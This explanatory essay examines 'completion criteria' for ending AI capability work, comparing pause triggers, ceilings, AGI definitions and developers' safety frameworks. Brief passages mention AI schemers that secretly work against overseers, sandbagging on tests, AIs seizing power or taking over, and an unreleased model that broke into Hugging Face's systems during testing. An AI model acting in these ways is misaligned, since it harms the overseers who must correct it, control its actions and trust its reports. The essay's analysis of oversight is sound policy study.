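# Defining Completion Criteria for AI Capability Development

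## What is a completion criterion, and why would a developer want one?

A completion criterion is a condition, set in advance, for when an AI developer will stop working to make its systems more capable. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build successive generations of models and expect each to do more than the last. A developer with a completion criterion would have written down, while that work was still going on, what counts as enough. Once it met the criterion, it would turn to other work, such as making its models cheaper or safer, or finding uses for them.

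"Completion criterion" is not a settled term in the field. People who write about limits on AI mostly discuss thresholds, tripwires and pauses, which are easy to mistake for plans to finish capability development.

### Ending, pausing, capping and slowing

Four kinds of limit come up in these debates, and they differ mainly in what happens to the work once the limit bites.

| Limit | Effect on capability work | Example |
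|---|---|---|
| Completion criterion | Ends it | "Once a model of ours passes this test, we build no stronger one." |
| Pause trigger | Stops it until stated safeguards are in place | "If a model can guide a novice to a biological weapon, we halt until users can no longer get that help from it." |
| Capability ceiling | Keeps it below a level, for good or until someone raises the level | "No developer trains a model beyond this score until we know how to monitor such models." |
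| Limit on speed | Slows it, with no end point | "We no more than double our training compute each year." |

Pause triggers have the most worked-out theory. The Carnegie Endowment published a primer on them in 2024 under the name "if-then commitments". If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. The primer's main example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The hypothetical user is a malicious person with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. The tripwire is the point at which the model's advice would give that person a substantial chance (more than 10 percent, for instance) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. A developer whose model crosses it may offer the model only where a determined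 user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the developer cannot meet both conditions, it should not deploy or even keep the model until it can, after which work resumes.

A capability threshold is a level of ability that obliges a developer to act. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compare capability thresholds with thresholds based on training compute and on risk itself. Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into building a model, is easy to measure but a very imperfect guide to danger. Risk is what people care about, but estimates of it are still highly unreliable. Capability is a better guide to danger than compute and can be estimated more reliably than risk, so they recommend that companies rely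 on it for now. A completion criterion would probably have to be based on capability for the same reason.

Under a ceiling, the developer commits to staying below the level. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one in November 2026. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the central passage. Under his proposal, developers would agree on limits, based partly on how well a model predicts text, and would not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached "a certain concrete milestone".

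A limit on the speed of AI development doesn't require a final capability level. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take longer over each step to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) listed "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" among five principles for legislation. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building their own successors.

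These distinctions are less firm than they look in a table. A pause trigger ends capability work just as a completion criterion would if nobody manages to build the required safeguards, and so does a ceiling that nobody raises. But in those cases the developer still wants to go further and is waiting for permission, whereas a developer that meets a completion criterion has what it set out to get.

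### The six parts

Suppose a developer wants a model that can take over routine software maintenance, and wants nothing beyond that. It publishes the following criterion. A model passes if it completes 160 of 200 maintenance jobs, each of which would take an experienced engineer about a week. Before the test, an outside team has three months and a fixed budget to get the best performance they can from the model, which then has one attempt at each job. An independent auditor runs the test and announces the result. If the model passes, the developer ends every training run and research project aimed at greater capability. Nobody may reopen the question for three years. After that, only the auditor and the developer's board can reopen it, and they must act jointly and publish their reasons.

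A completion criterion has six parts: a task set, a pass mark, elicitation rules, a judge, the work that stops when the criterion is met, and a rule for reopening the question. A criterion missing any of these fails, and how it fails depends on which part is missing.

Without the task set, the criterion is only a promise to stop when models "can do software maintenance". Some engineers would say models had reached that point early, and others would never say so. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) say in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that, for any capability threshold, experts who see the results should be able to agree whether a model has passed it. A benchmark, which is a list of jobs with checkable outcomes and a method for scoring them, comes much closer to meeting that standard than a job description does.

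Writing a good completion criterion is harder than it sounds. Gekker and colleagues give the example of a test in which a model must find and exploit a security flaw in some code. If the flaw was in the training data, the model may produce the solution from memory. Otherwise, it may look the solution up if it has internet access. Removing that access makes the test less realistic, because a real attacker would have it. The task set therefore has to specify the test conditions as well as the problems.

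The length of the jobs matters too. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues at the evaluation organisation METR measure models by their 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. They measure a task's length by how long a skilled human takes to do it. If the 200 jobs are typical of the tasks behind the measurement, a model with a horizon of exactly one week would complete about 100 of them, 60 short of the developer's mark.

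Without a pass mark, a score of 124 out of 200 wouldn't settle whether to stop development. Those who want to continue could point to the 76 failures, and those who want to stop could point out that the developer can already hand over most of its maintenance to the model. A developer that sets a pass mark also needs a rule about repeating the test. A model with a 78 percent chance of completing any given job is just short of the standard, but by luck it would reach the pass mark of 160 in a little over one test in four. If the developer could run the test three times and report the best result, the model would pass about 60 percent of the time.

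Setting the mark very high causes other problems. Benchmarks contain mistakes, and if three of the 200 jobs reject correct solutions, no model can score 199 without cheating. Scores also bunch together near the top until the benchmark no longer separates a strong model from a stronger one, which is called saturation. And a developer that tests only finished models may find that the latest one is already far past the mark. For if-then commitments, the Carnegie Endowment suggests a buffer, so that the developer acts when tests suggest the capability is near, before it is clearly present. A developer that wants to avoid overshooting would want a similar buffer.

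Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools or further training. A large part of it is the harness, the software around the model during a test, which supplies its tools and memory and sets how often it can retry. The Carnegie Endowment warns that a model that seems to lack a capability may show it with different prompts or further training, or with better tools. Without rules for elicitation, the same model can pass or fail depending on who sets up the test.

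The number of attempts allowed can determine whether the same model meets a completion criterion. Suppose a model completes each of 200 jobs half the time. With one attempt per job, it completes about 100, and the developer keeps building. With five independent attempts per job, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 percent. If any success counts, the model completes about 194 jobs, and the developer is finished.

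If the criterion doesn't name a judge, the developer judges its own work while its business depends on the result. Gekker and colleagues would also have the designers decide whether experts interpret the results or the verdict is automatic. An automatic verdict leaves less room for argument, but an expert can notice that the harness was broken or that the model had seen the answers. The invented criterion doesn't specify which to use, so its auditor would face that question on the first disputed job.

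Gekker and colleagues would decide which work stops before anyone writes a test task, because the decision that depends on a test affects its whole design. A developer that promises only to "stop" could still train new models in private and withhold them from the public. It could also give up training from scratch and keep improving an old model. Even careful wording leaves some cases hard to classify. A project that halves the cost of running a model looks like routine maintenance, but it lets users make twice as many attempts for the same money, and more attempts can amount to more capability.

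The last part is the rule for reopening the criterion. If nobody can ever revisit it, it binds the developer even after the 200 jobs prove to be badly chosen, and the developer will probably abandon it eventually. But a criterion that the developer can revisit whenever it likes doesn't commit it to anything. The escape clauses that the Carnegie Endowment describes are a kind of reopening rule, because they let a developer stop keeping its commitments if someone not bound by them is close to building more capable models. Pachocki's proposal depends heavily on a reopening rule, since it calls for a limit that developers lift later. However, Reuters reported that the proposal does not specify what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence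 Metric* (2026).

### A limit without tasks: the 2023 open letter

The best-known early attempt at a limit was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Published in March 2023, it called on all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, but it included no set of tasks to define that limit. More than 30,000 people signed. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, with a government moratorium if the labs could not arrange it quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols.

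A reference model is a convenient basis for a limit. Everyone knew which system the signatories meant, and no one had to agree on a test first. But the letter gives no scale for measuring "more powerful". A new model might beat GPT-4 at chemistry and do worse at law, or match it with far less training compute, and the letter doesn't specify how such cases should be decided or by whom. The proposed pause was also limited in length, and the letter explicitly states that it is not meant to halt AI development in general.

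Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and others argued that the letter ignored present misuse in favour of hypothetical future threats, according to The Indian Express. Amodei has a different objection, which he still held in 2026 while arguing for a slowdown himself. He thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, so the extra time would have been wasted. This objection applies more to limits pegged to the newest model than to limits in general, because those take effect at whatever level of capability the field has reached, while a limit based on specific tasks takes effect only when some model can do them.

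### Why settle it in advance

The main reason to commit to a criterion early is that the decision gets harder with time. By the day a model passes the test, the developer has spent the money, customers are waiting, and a rival may be close behind. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies have strong incentives to argue in hindsight that a risk is acceptable, and that a limit set beforehand can prevent this. The limits they discuss are risk thresholds, which cap the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The same reasoning applies to capability tests. Gekker and colleagues find disputes while a test is being designed far less damaging than disputes over its results.

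However, a firm line also gives the company more reason to produce low estimates, as Koessler and colleagues recognize. Wishful thinking then distorts the measurement instead of the line, so an early commitment may achieve little without elicitation rules and a judge.

A published condition such as "160 of 200, one attempt each" also gives outside auditors something they can test, unlike a promise to stop "when the time is right". The Carnegie Endowment expects the success of if-then commitments to depend in the long run on qualified external auditors and on regulation to back up the promises. Amodei begins his plan with outside evaluators who have ongoing, employee-like access to a company, because without them nobody could verify that it was keeping to the agreed pace.

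People disagree widely about when dangerous capabilities will arrive, or whether they will, and the Carnegie Endowment presents if-then commitments as a compromise. People who expect the danger soon can expect safeguards soon, while those who think it is far off expect to fund little more than some testing. This works well for a pause trigger, because a sceptic who turns out to be wrong loses only some time and the cost of the safeguards. Under a completion criterion, the same sceptic would have to give up every capability beyond the stopping point. People can still agree on a criterion without agreeing on dates, but they would also need to agree that the capabilities beyond it are not worth having, or not worth the danger.

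People who write a criterion know little about the systems it will apply to, and the Carnegie Endowment concedes that today's tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning. Stopping also gives up any benefits stronger systems would have brought, while rivals who never promised to stop carry on. Amodei wants to slow down, but he cites the benefits and the rivals in calling a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

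## Could a developer say that it has built enough?

Stopping is easiest to justify when the task set records what the developer wanted, so that completing it is a success. The imaginary developer with 200 maintenance jobs wanted a software maintainer, and once a model passes, it has one. (A developer can also build a list from dangers, in which case completing it is a warning.)

People disagree about what AI capabilities should be enough for. Some writers on AI risk would build only what a single decisive task requires. Others would stop once models serve ordinary uses so well that stronger ones are not worth building. Several companies have named artificial general intelligence (AGI) as their goal, meaning roughly a system as capable as people at most mental work. A developer could in principle use a checklist to judge whether it had reached that goal.

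### Enough for one decisive job

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on the dangers of advanced AI, worked out the decisive-job version in 2016 and 2017 on Arbital, an online encyclopedia. He described an AGI that carries out orders of limited scope. According to Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, a bounded amount of effort completes such an order, and further effort doesn't improve the result by the system's own criteria. If its users ask for one pink car, it paints one car pink and stops. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a genie. He contrasts it with a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals on its own and would presumably improve itself as far as it could.

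A genie needs only enough power to carry out its orders. If its builders know which tasks they want done, they can in principle stop increasing its power at the level those tasks require, provided they can solve the safety problems involved.

Yudkowsky's choice of task comes from what he called the minimality principle. He expected the first AGI to appear when any increase in power brought more danger and other teams were close behind. Arbital's *Minimality principle* therefore proposes that the first AGI carry out the least dangerous plan that keeps the next AGIs from destroying the world six months later. "Least dangerous" refers to the thinking the plan requires of the AI, so a plan with some alarming physical steps could be safer than a gentle-looking one that required the AI to search for strategies across every field of knowledge at once. The principle also applies inside the system,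 where such searches should be rare and visible to the programmers, who would have to approve each one.

This completion criterion has only one task, preventing other AGIs from destroying the world, and the reason for stopping there is clear. But nobody can rehearse that task, so the developer would have to infer from smaller tests that its model could do it. The task also puts people off. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a critical post about plans for a single world-changing act, points out that such a plan needs staff who are willing to violate other companies' property and cross state boundaries. A chief executive would find it unnerving to employ them, since they might one day turn on the company. Even if the plan works, the people who hold a task-directed AGI face a continuing temptation to misuse it, which Arbital lists as the obvious disadvantage of such an AGI.

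Redwood Research's later proposal, *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, also looks for the minimum capability a job requires, but for a different job. It considers handing AI systems virtually all the work of making their successors safe, together with the strategic decisions. It recommends giving this work to AIs only slightly more capable than the minimum needed to automate safety research and strategy. Weaker systems are less likely to be schemers (AIs that secretly work against the people in charge), are easier to oversee, and would have more trouble seizing power. The first systems given this work probably shouldn't be smarter than top human experts, though they might work more than 30 times as fast.

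But it isn't clear which skills the minimum includes. The post tentatively suggests, for example, that the AIs would not need to learn new things as well as the best human experts, because they can compensate with more data. If that guess is wrong, a developer that stopped at the minimum would have a system that couldn't do the job.

### Enough for ordinary use

The case for stopping at ordinary usefulness is mostly about cost. In *When will language models be good enough?* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel compares language models to airliners. In the 1960s, after years of steady gains in speed and capacity, Boeing considered the 747 secondary to its planned supersonic airliner. Some sixty years later, most airliners still resemble the 747, because halving the time it took to cross the Atlantic was not worth the expense and noise. Raffel wonders whether language models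 will follow the same course.

He cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training a model grows roughly fivefold each year, so three more years at that rate would multiply it by 125. Meanwhile, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, so a developer that stayed at its current level could train an equivalent model two years later with about an eighth of the computing power.

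Raffel also doubts that most users would notice the gains. The programmer Simon Willison asked Fable, one of Anthropic's strongest models, to fix a small display bug, and it built a framework for running the app and taking screenshots before making a two-line change. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better. Someone who wants a taco recipe also doesn't need a model that can solve open problems in mathematics. He points to many reports that free-to-download models running on modest home computers come close to the best coding models of late 2025. He suspects that a "big enough" model is much smaller than today's largest ones, and suggests that developers work on shrinking good-enough models instead of scaling.

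A developer could try to turn this into a criterion by sampling its customers' requests and stopping once they would no longer pay the extra cost of a stronger model's answers. Raffel doesn't propose this test, and it would be an odd one, because the result would depend on prices as much as on ability. A model that isn't worth its cost in March may be worth it in November if chips have become cheaper, which would give the developer a reason to start again. Supersonic travel likewise turned out to be too expensive, and Boeing hadn't decided in advance that the 747 was fast enough. Expense can end a line of development, but it doesn't commit anyone to staying stopped if the price falls.

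### Enough to count as AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". A developer that promised to stop at AGI would still have to decide which work counts, which humans to compare against, and how to run the comparison. Several researchers have tried to specify these criteria.

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) grades systems by performance and breadth of ability. An "emerging" AGI does about as well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better, over a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A "competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The comparison group is people who have the skill in question, so a model's English writing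 is compared with that of literate adults. In 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as emerging.

Morris and colleagues thought most earlier definitions of AGI fitted the competent level best, but matched OpenAI's to virtuoso. If two developers each promised to stop at "AGI", one could therefore mean the 50th percentile and the other the 99th. Morris and colleagues would let a developer claim a level based on a demonstration, before the system has replaced any workers. But they don't supply the tests, and they are wary of short lists of tasks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had proposed five, including understanding a film and writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines. They write that a system that fails some of these may not be an AGI, but it is unclear whether passing all five would make it one.

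*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) measures capability by time instead. It defines a "t-AGI" as a system that beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A one-minute AGI beats them at answering questions about short passages, a one-hour AGI at taking exams and diagnosing patients, and a one-month AGI at founding a company or writing an operating system. A one-year AGI is better at basically everything. A developer could choose a value of t and stop once its system reached it.

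This resembles METR's time horizon but is more demanding, because METR asks only that a model complete tasks of a given length half the time. Both measures have the weakness that jobs of equal length can differ enormously. One commenter on Ngo's post compared summarising a 10,000-page book with a month of original research into a new kind of laser sensor. He expected AI to manage the summary soon, but thought language models would never manage the research without new algorithms. Ngo replied that a good summary would take longer than a month, and that AI should become able to do different one-month tasks closer together in time than people would otherwise expect, though not all at once.

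A developer that chose a long t would also get much more capability than its criterion required. Ngo expects the first AGI at a given task length to be far better than any human at tasks one-hundredth as long. If that is right, a developer that set out to build a 100-day AGI would end up with a system far better than any human at one-day tasks.

The most literal checklist is *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. Their standard is the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which they divide into ten abilities taken from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. Each counts for 10 percent, and a system that scores 100 percent is an AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 a little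 under 60, and neither earned anything for storing long-term memories. If a developer set the pass mark at 90 percent, a model could pass without being able to remember anything from one day to the next.

Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, tries to avoid the word "AGI" because it "practically begs to be watered down". By early 2026 some people were already claiming that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition. Cotra disagreed, since the model could not yet run a vending machine at a profit, but she didn't think the argument mattered much. Her alternative is a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AIs and robots that could go on making chips, power and copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. This milestone is much harder to water down. It would be a terrible completion criterion, though, and Cotra doesn't propose it as one. She uses it to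 forecast when AIs could take over the world, and warns against waiting for it before putting safeguards in place.

### When AGI was a contract term

For several years, whether OpenAI had reached AGI was also a legal question. In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI" technology to Microsoft, which was investing in the company. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how that phrase led to a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare it too early.

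The charter's wording was too loose for a contract worth billions. In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies contained a firmer test. Under it, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents the profit requirement as an addition to the charter's test, so the systems would also have had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work.

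Profit is easier to audit than intelligence, but it depends on prices, competitors and costs as well as on what a model can do. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of about $10 billion, according to Playtech's *OpenAI își crește veniturile cu 50%, dar pierde și mai mulți bani*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Even that loss wouldn't have settled whether OpenAI had met the criterion, because the reported wording refers to what the systems are *able* to earn. Lawyers could have disputed how much the models might earn under better management.

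In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement so that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft's exclusive rights and OpenAI's revenue-share payments would still last until AGI, so they depended on the panel's decision. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. But its rights to models and products now ran through 2032 regardless of the panel's decision, and covered models built after AGI.

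In February 2026 the two companies stated that the definition and the process were unchanged, but by the end of April they had dropped both. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison inferred that the clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reported that the expert panel and any formal duty to announce AGI were gone too.

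The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that the immediate cause of the renegotiation was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, so the definition may not have been what ended the clause. The clause was also never a completion criterion, because OpenAI could have kept building stronger models after the panel's verdict. But it shows how two companies with a lot of money at stake handled a milestone they couldn't easily define. They tried a slogan, then a profit figure, then a panel of experts, and ended up with calendar dates.

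### Would enough stay enough?

Even if a developer writes down what it wants and builds a model that meets those criteria, customers will want more. Once the model handles routine maintenance, they will ask it to redesign the software, and last year's criteria will seem too modest. OpenAI's sales in late 2026 give some idea of the pressure. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (Hindustan Times, 2026), a Wall Street Journal story, describes a surge in sales after GPT-6 launched in September, followed by a lukewarm reception for GPT-6.2. At the end of November, OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its internal forecast.

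The surge fits the idea that people want more as models improve. The stall could mean that many customers already had what they needed, as Raffel would suspect, but it could also mean that GPT-6.2 wasn't much better or that customers preferred Anthropic's products. Either way, a developer whose sales depend on its newest model will find it hard to say that the previous one was good enough.

The best reply is that a developer can meet a completion criterion even if its wants later change, because the criterion covers only what it wanted when it wrote the list. Yudkowsky's genie, likewise, is finished with the pink car even though there are other cars. New wants have to go through the reopening rule. This seems workable for a hospital network or a government agency that needs a tool for its own use. But an AI company mostly wants revenue, and no list of tasks will ever satisfy that want.

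A system that is capable enough to deliver the benefits may also be capable enough to do serious harm. Yudkowsky, in *Limited AGI*, warns that limiting a system to the domain its builders care about is harder than it looks, because skill in one domain can often be derived from more general skills. One of Raffel's examples of how much modest models can do supports this warning. It is a recent AI worm, a malicious program that spreads by itself, which apparently ran on a mediocre local model inside a sophisticated harness. A developer that stopped at that level because ordinary users had all they needed would already have built a system too capable to be safe.

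In *Bounded AI might be viable*, Mateusz imagines one threshold above which AI delivers much of the benefit of superintelligence and another above which it risks catastrophe. He hopes that the first is lower, leaving a "Goldilocks Zone" between them. Systems in this zone would be lopsided, with strong abilities in some areas and weak ones in others. A drug research assistant, for example, could read the literature and design experiments but would be bad at persuading people and unable to copy itself to other computers. AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, already fits this description. Mateusz also notes that the general models of early 2025 were lopsided without anyone trying to make them so. OpenAI's o1 could answer PhD-level questions but couldn't play perfect tic-tac-toe. AlphaFold is better evidence, because those general models are long out of date and later training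 can close gaps that earlier training left by accident.

This means a developer has to keep a second list, of things the model must *not* be able to do, and test the whole system against it, since a model can do more inside a harness than alone. In some fields the two lists conflict. Mateusz's software engineer must write good code but be unable to plant backdoors, and it is hard to picture a good engineer who couldn't plant one. How much room the zone leaves depends partly on how closely different abilities rise together, which is a statistical question.

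To set safe bounds on a system, people have to understand the domain it works in, and Mateusz thinks they understand alignment research too poorly for that. He would let a bounded system do only the parts of that research that people can reliably check, which would exclude the job for which Redwood wants its minimum.

Redwood's minimum is also a strange place to stop because the AIs would be taking over AI development itself. They would build more capable successors, and by default they would have to keep ahead of rival projects to handle the dangers those projects create. Human researchers' work would be more or less finished, but capabilities would keep rising, possibly faster than before. More modest systems raise a milder form of the problem. A model that can maintain any software can maintain the developer's training code, and so can speed up work on the next model even if nobody built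 it for that.

Redwood answers that the first AIs would help determine *whether* to build stronger ones. They could also buy time, for instance by helping to coordinate with foreign rivals, and the post mentions a pause of several decades for human alignment research as an acceptable but harder outcome. A developer could go further and write into its criterion that its models must stop any research its staff must stop. That would make the minimum a real end point, but the AIs would be unable to keep ahead of rivals. The developer would then need some other way to hold those rivals back, which is the job Yudkowsky wanted the first AGI to do.

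## Which concrete criteria have been written down?

AI developers have published many conditions for stopping or holding back their work, but none of the best-known ones is a completion criterion. Most are pause triggers, and most appear in frontier safety frameworks, which are developers' policies on which capabilities require which safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the firmest wording on halting. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the coding start-up Magic have published similar policies, and OpenAI's 2018 charter also contains a promise to stop.

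Developers revise these documents often, so the table gives the version from which each condition comes.

| Developer and version | Condition | Test named | What stops | What restarts it | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025: biology and chemistry | A model lets an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without people | None | Further development | Specifying safeguards that meet a "Critical standard" | Pause trigger |
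| OpenAI, April 2025: cybersecurity | A model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal | None | Further development | The same | Pause trigger |
| OpenAI, April 2025: self-improvement | A superhuman AI researcher, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months | None | Further development | The same | Pause trigger |
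| Anthropic, May 2025 | Two years of AI progress in one year | Growth in effective compute | Training, if required safeguards are missing | The safeguards | Pause trigger |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | For example, a model significantly helps a non-expert develop a known biological threat | None | Deployment or development, unless extra precautions are enough | Suitable safeguards | Pause trigger |
| Meta, 2025 | A model uniquely enables a catastrophic scenario, and Meta cannot reduce the risk | None | Development | A way to reduce the risk | Pause trigger |
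| xAI, August 2025 | A model answers too many forbidden questions or is dishonest too often | A set of forbidden questions; MASK | Release | Better scores | Release condition |
| Magic, 2024 | A model scores above 50 percent | LiveCodeBench | Development, if tests for dangerous capabilities are not ready | Finishing those tests | Pause trigger |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | A safety-minded rival comes close to AGI | None | Competition with that rival | Nothing stated | None of the four kinds |

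### OpenAI's Critical thresholds

OpenAI sets two thresholds in each of three areas. A model reaches the lower threshold, High, if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing the model. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent", and OpenAI must then protect it during development even if no release is planned.

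At all three Critical thresholds, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this lets OpenAI resume development once it has described the safeguards, even if it has built none of them. Another rule partly prevents this by requiring safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. But the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI postponed defining the standard itself.

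The first version of the framework, from December 2023, had a simpler rule. OpenAI could continue developing a model only if its risk score, after accounting for safeguards, was "high" or lower. A halt would therefore have lasted until the safeguards worked well enough to lower the score, which is a stricter condition than specifying them.

The 2025 wording also does not specify what "further development" covers. OpenAI might stop work only on the model that crossed the threshold, or on all models of that strength.

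The self-improvement threshold comes closest to a limit on capability in general, because it concerns the research that makes models more capable. A model reaches it when it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research and development. Either of two indicators is enough. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a model causing a generational improvement in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is an improvement equivalent to the step from its model o1 to o3, made in four weeks.

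By that example, a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. If "several months" means six, OpenAI would go through about six such generations before it met the lagging indicator. Six months at five times the old pace equals 30 months of progress at the old pace, and the build-up would add more. A critical LessWrong post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, puts the total at roughly three years. That figure assumes the pace stays at five times the old one, but the post says it would probably rise quickly to ten or twenty times.

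The post also argues that nobody could measure the lagging indicator. OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement or explain how to compare one release with another. To show how imprecise the measurements are, the post cites Epoch AI's estimate of how fast the algorithms for the main phase of training improve, which has a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Much recent progress came from later phases of training, which researchers measure even less precisely.

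The post favors a threshold like Anthropic's twofold one because OpenAI's would take effect too late. But if the pace of progress is uncertain by a factor of three, a twofold acceleration could easily go unnoticed, while a fivefold one would be harder to miss. A lower threshold therefore gives developers an earlier but less reliable warning.

The leading indicator has no test, and the post dismisses it as too late to act on, because a model that met it would already be better at AI research than the best people. OpenAI is also trying to build something close to this. Fortune (2026) reports that the company hopes by March 2028 to have an automated AI researcher that would choose its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. Achieving that goal would also mean reaching OpenAI's Critical threshold if the system outperformed every human researcher.

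OpenAI has published some figures on its progress towards that goal. In mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. But this ratio measures how much work the agents do. If most of that work is routine, models may be improving little faster than before, so the ratio doesn't show how close OpenAI is to a fivefold acceleration. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as writing that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". This is another pause trigger, but it doesn't include a test for "safely".

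OpenAI judges all of this itself. For its automated tests, it sets "indicative thresholds", scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, weighs these scores with the rest of the evidence, so no score leads automatically to a halt. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

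OpenAI's elicitation rules are stronger. It commits to testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the most capable settings and the best available harness. It treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

The self-improvement threshold, the vaguest of the three, has also had the least outside testing. According to the LessWrong post, the safety report for GPT-5.5 lists outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests), but none for self-improvement.

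Even the cybersecurity threshold was hard for outsiders to apply. In July 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during testing, Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who said that if this didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain "how this threshold works". In August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in another model, Astra, and on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated it the company's first model at that level. Treating a model as Critical because that level can't be ruled out is cautious, but the threshold's wording doesn't require it, so OpenAI could apply a different standard of proof next time.

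In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any model became Critical, but it was still working on the update when Astra reached that level. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was in progress. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) says the company considered the framework, most of which dates to 2023, unsuited to the systems it was now building. The April 2025 version was still the relevant one on 27 October, when *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported on a second, much cheaper model at the Critical level.

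According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, a model must now also pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's own staff, and another before public release. These reviews can delay a particular model, but they don't set a level of capability at which OpenAI would stop building new ones.

### What other developers have promised

Anthropic's twofold threshold comes from version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic measured progress by effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for algorithmic improvements. It estimated that leading models' effective compute grew about 35-fold a year, on average, between 2018 and 2024. Two years of growth at that rate is roughly 1,000-fold (35 × 35), and a model would cross the threshold by causing that much growth in one year. An auditor could at least look for such a number,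 although effective compute is itself an estimate. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this version with one that no longer promises a pause whenever safeguards are inadequate.

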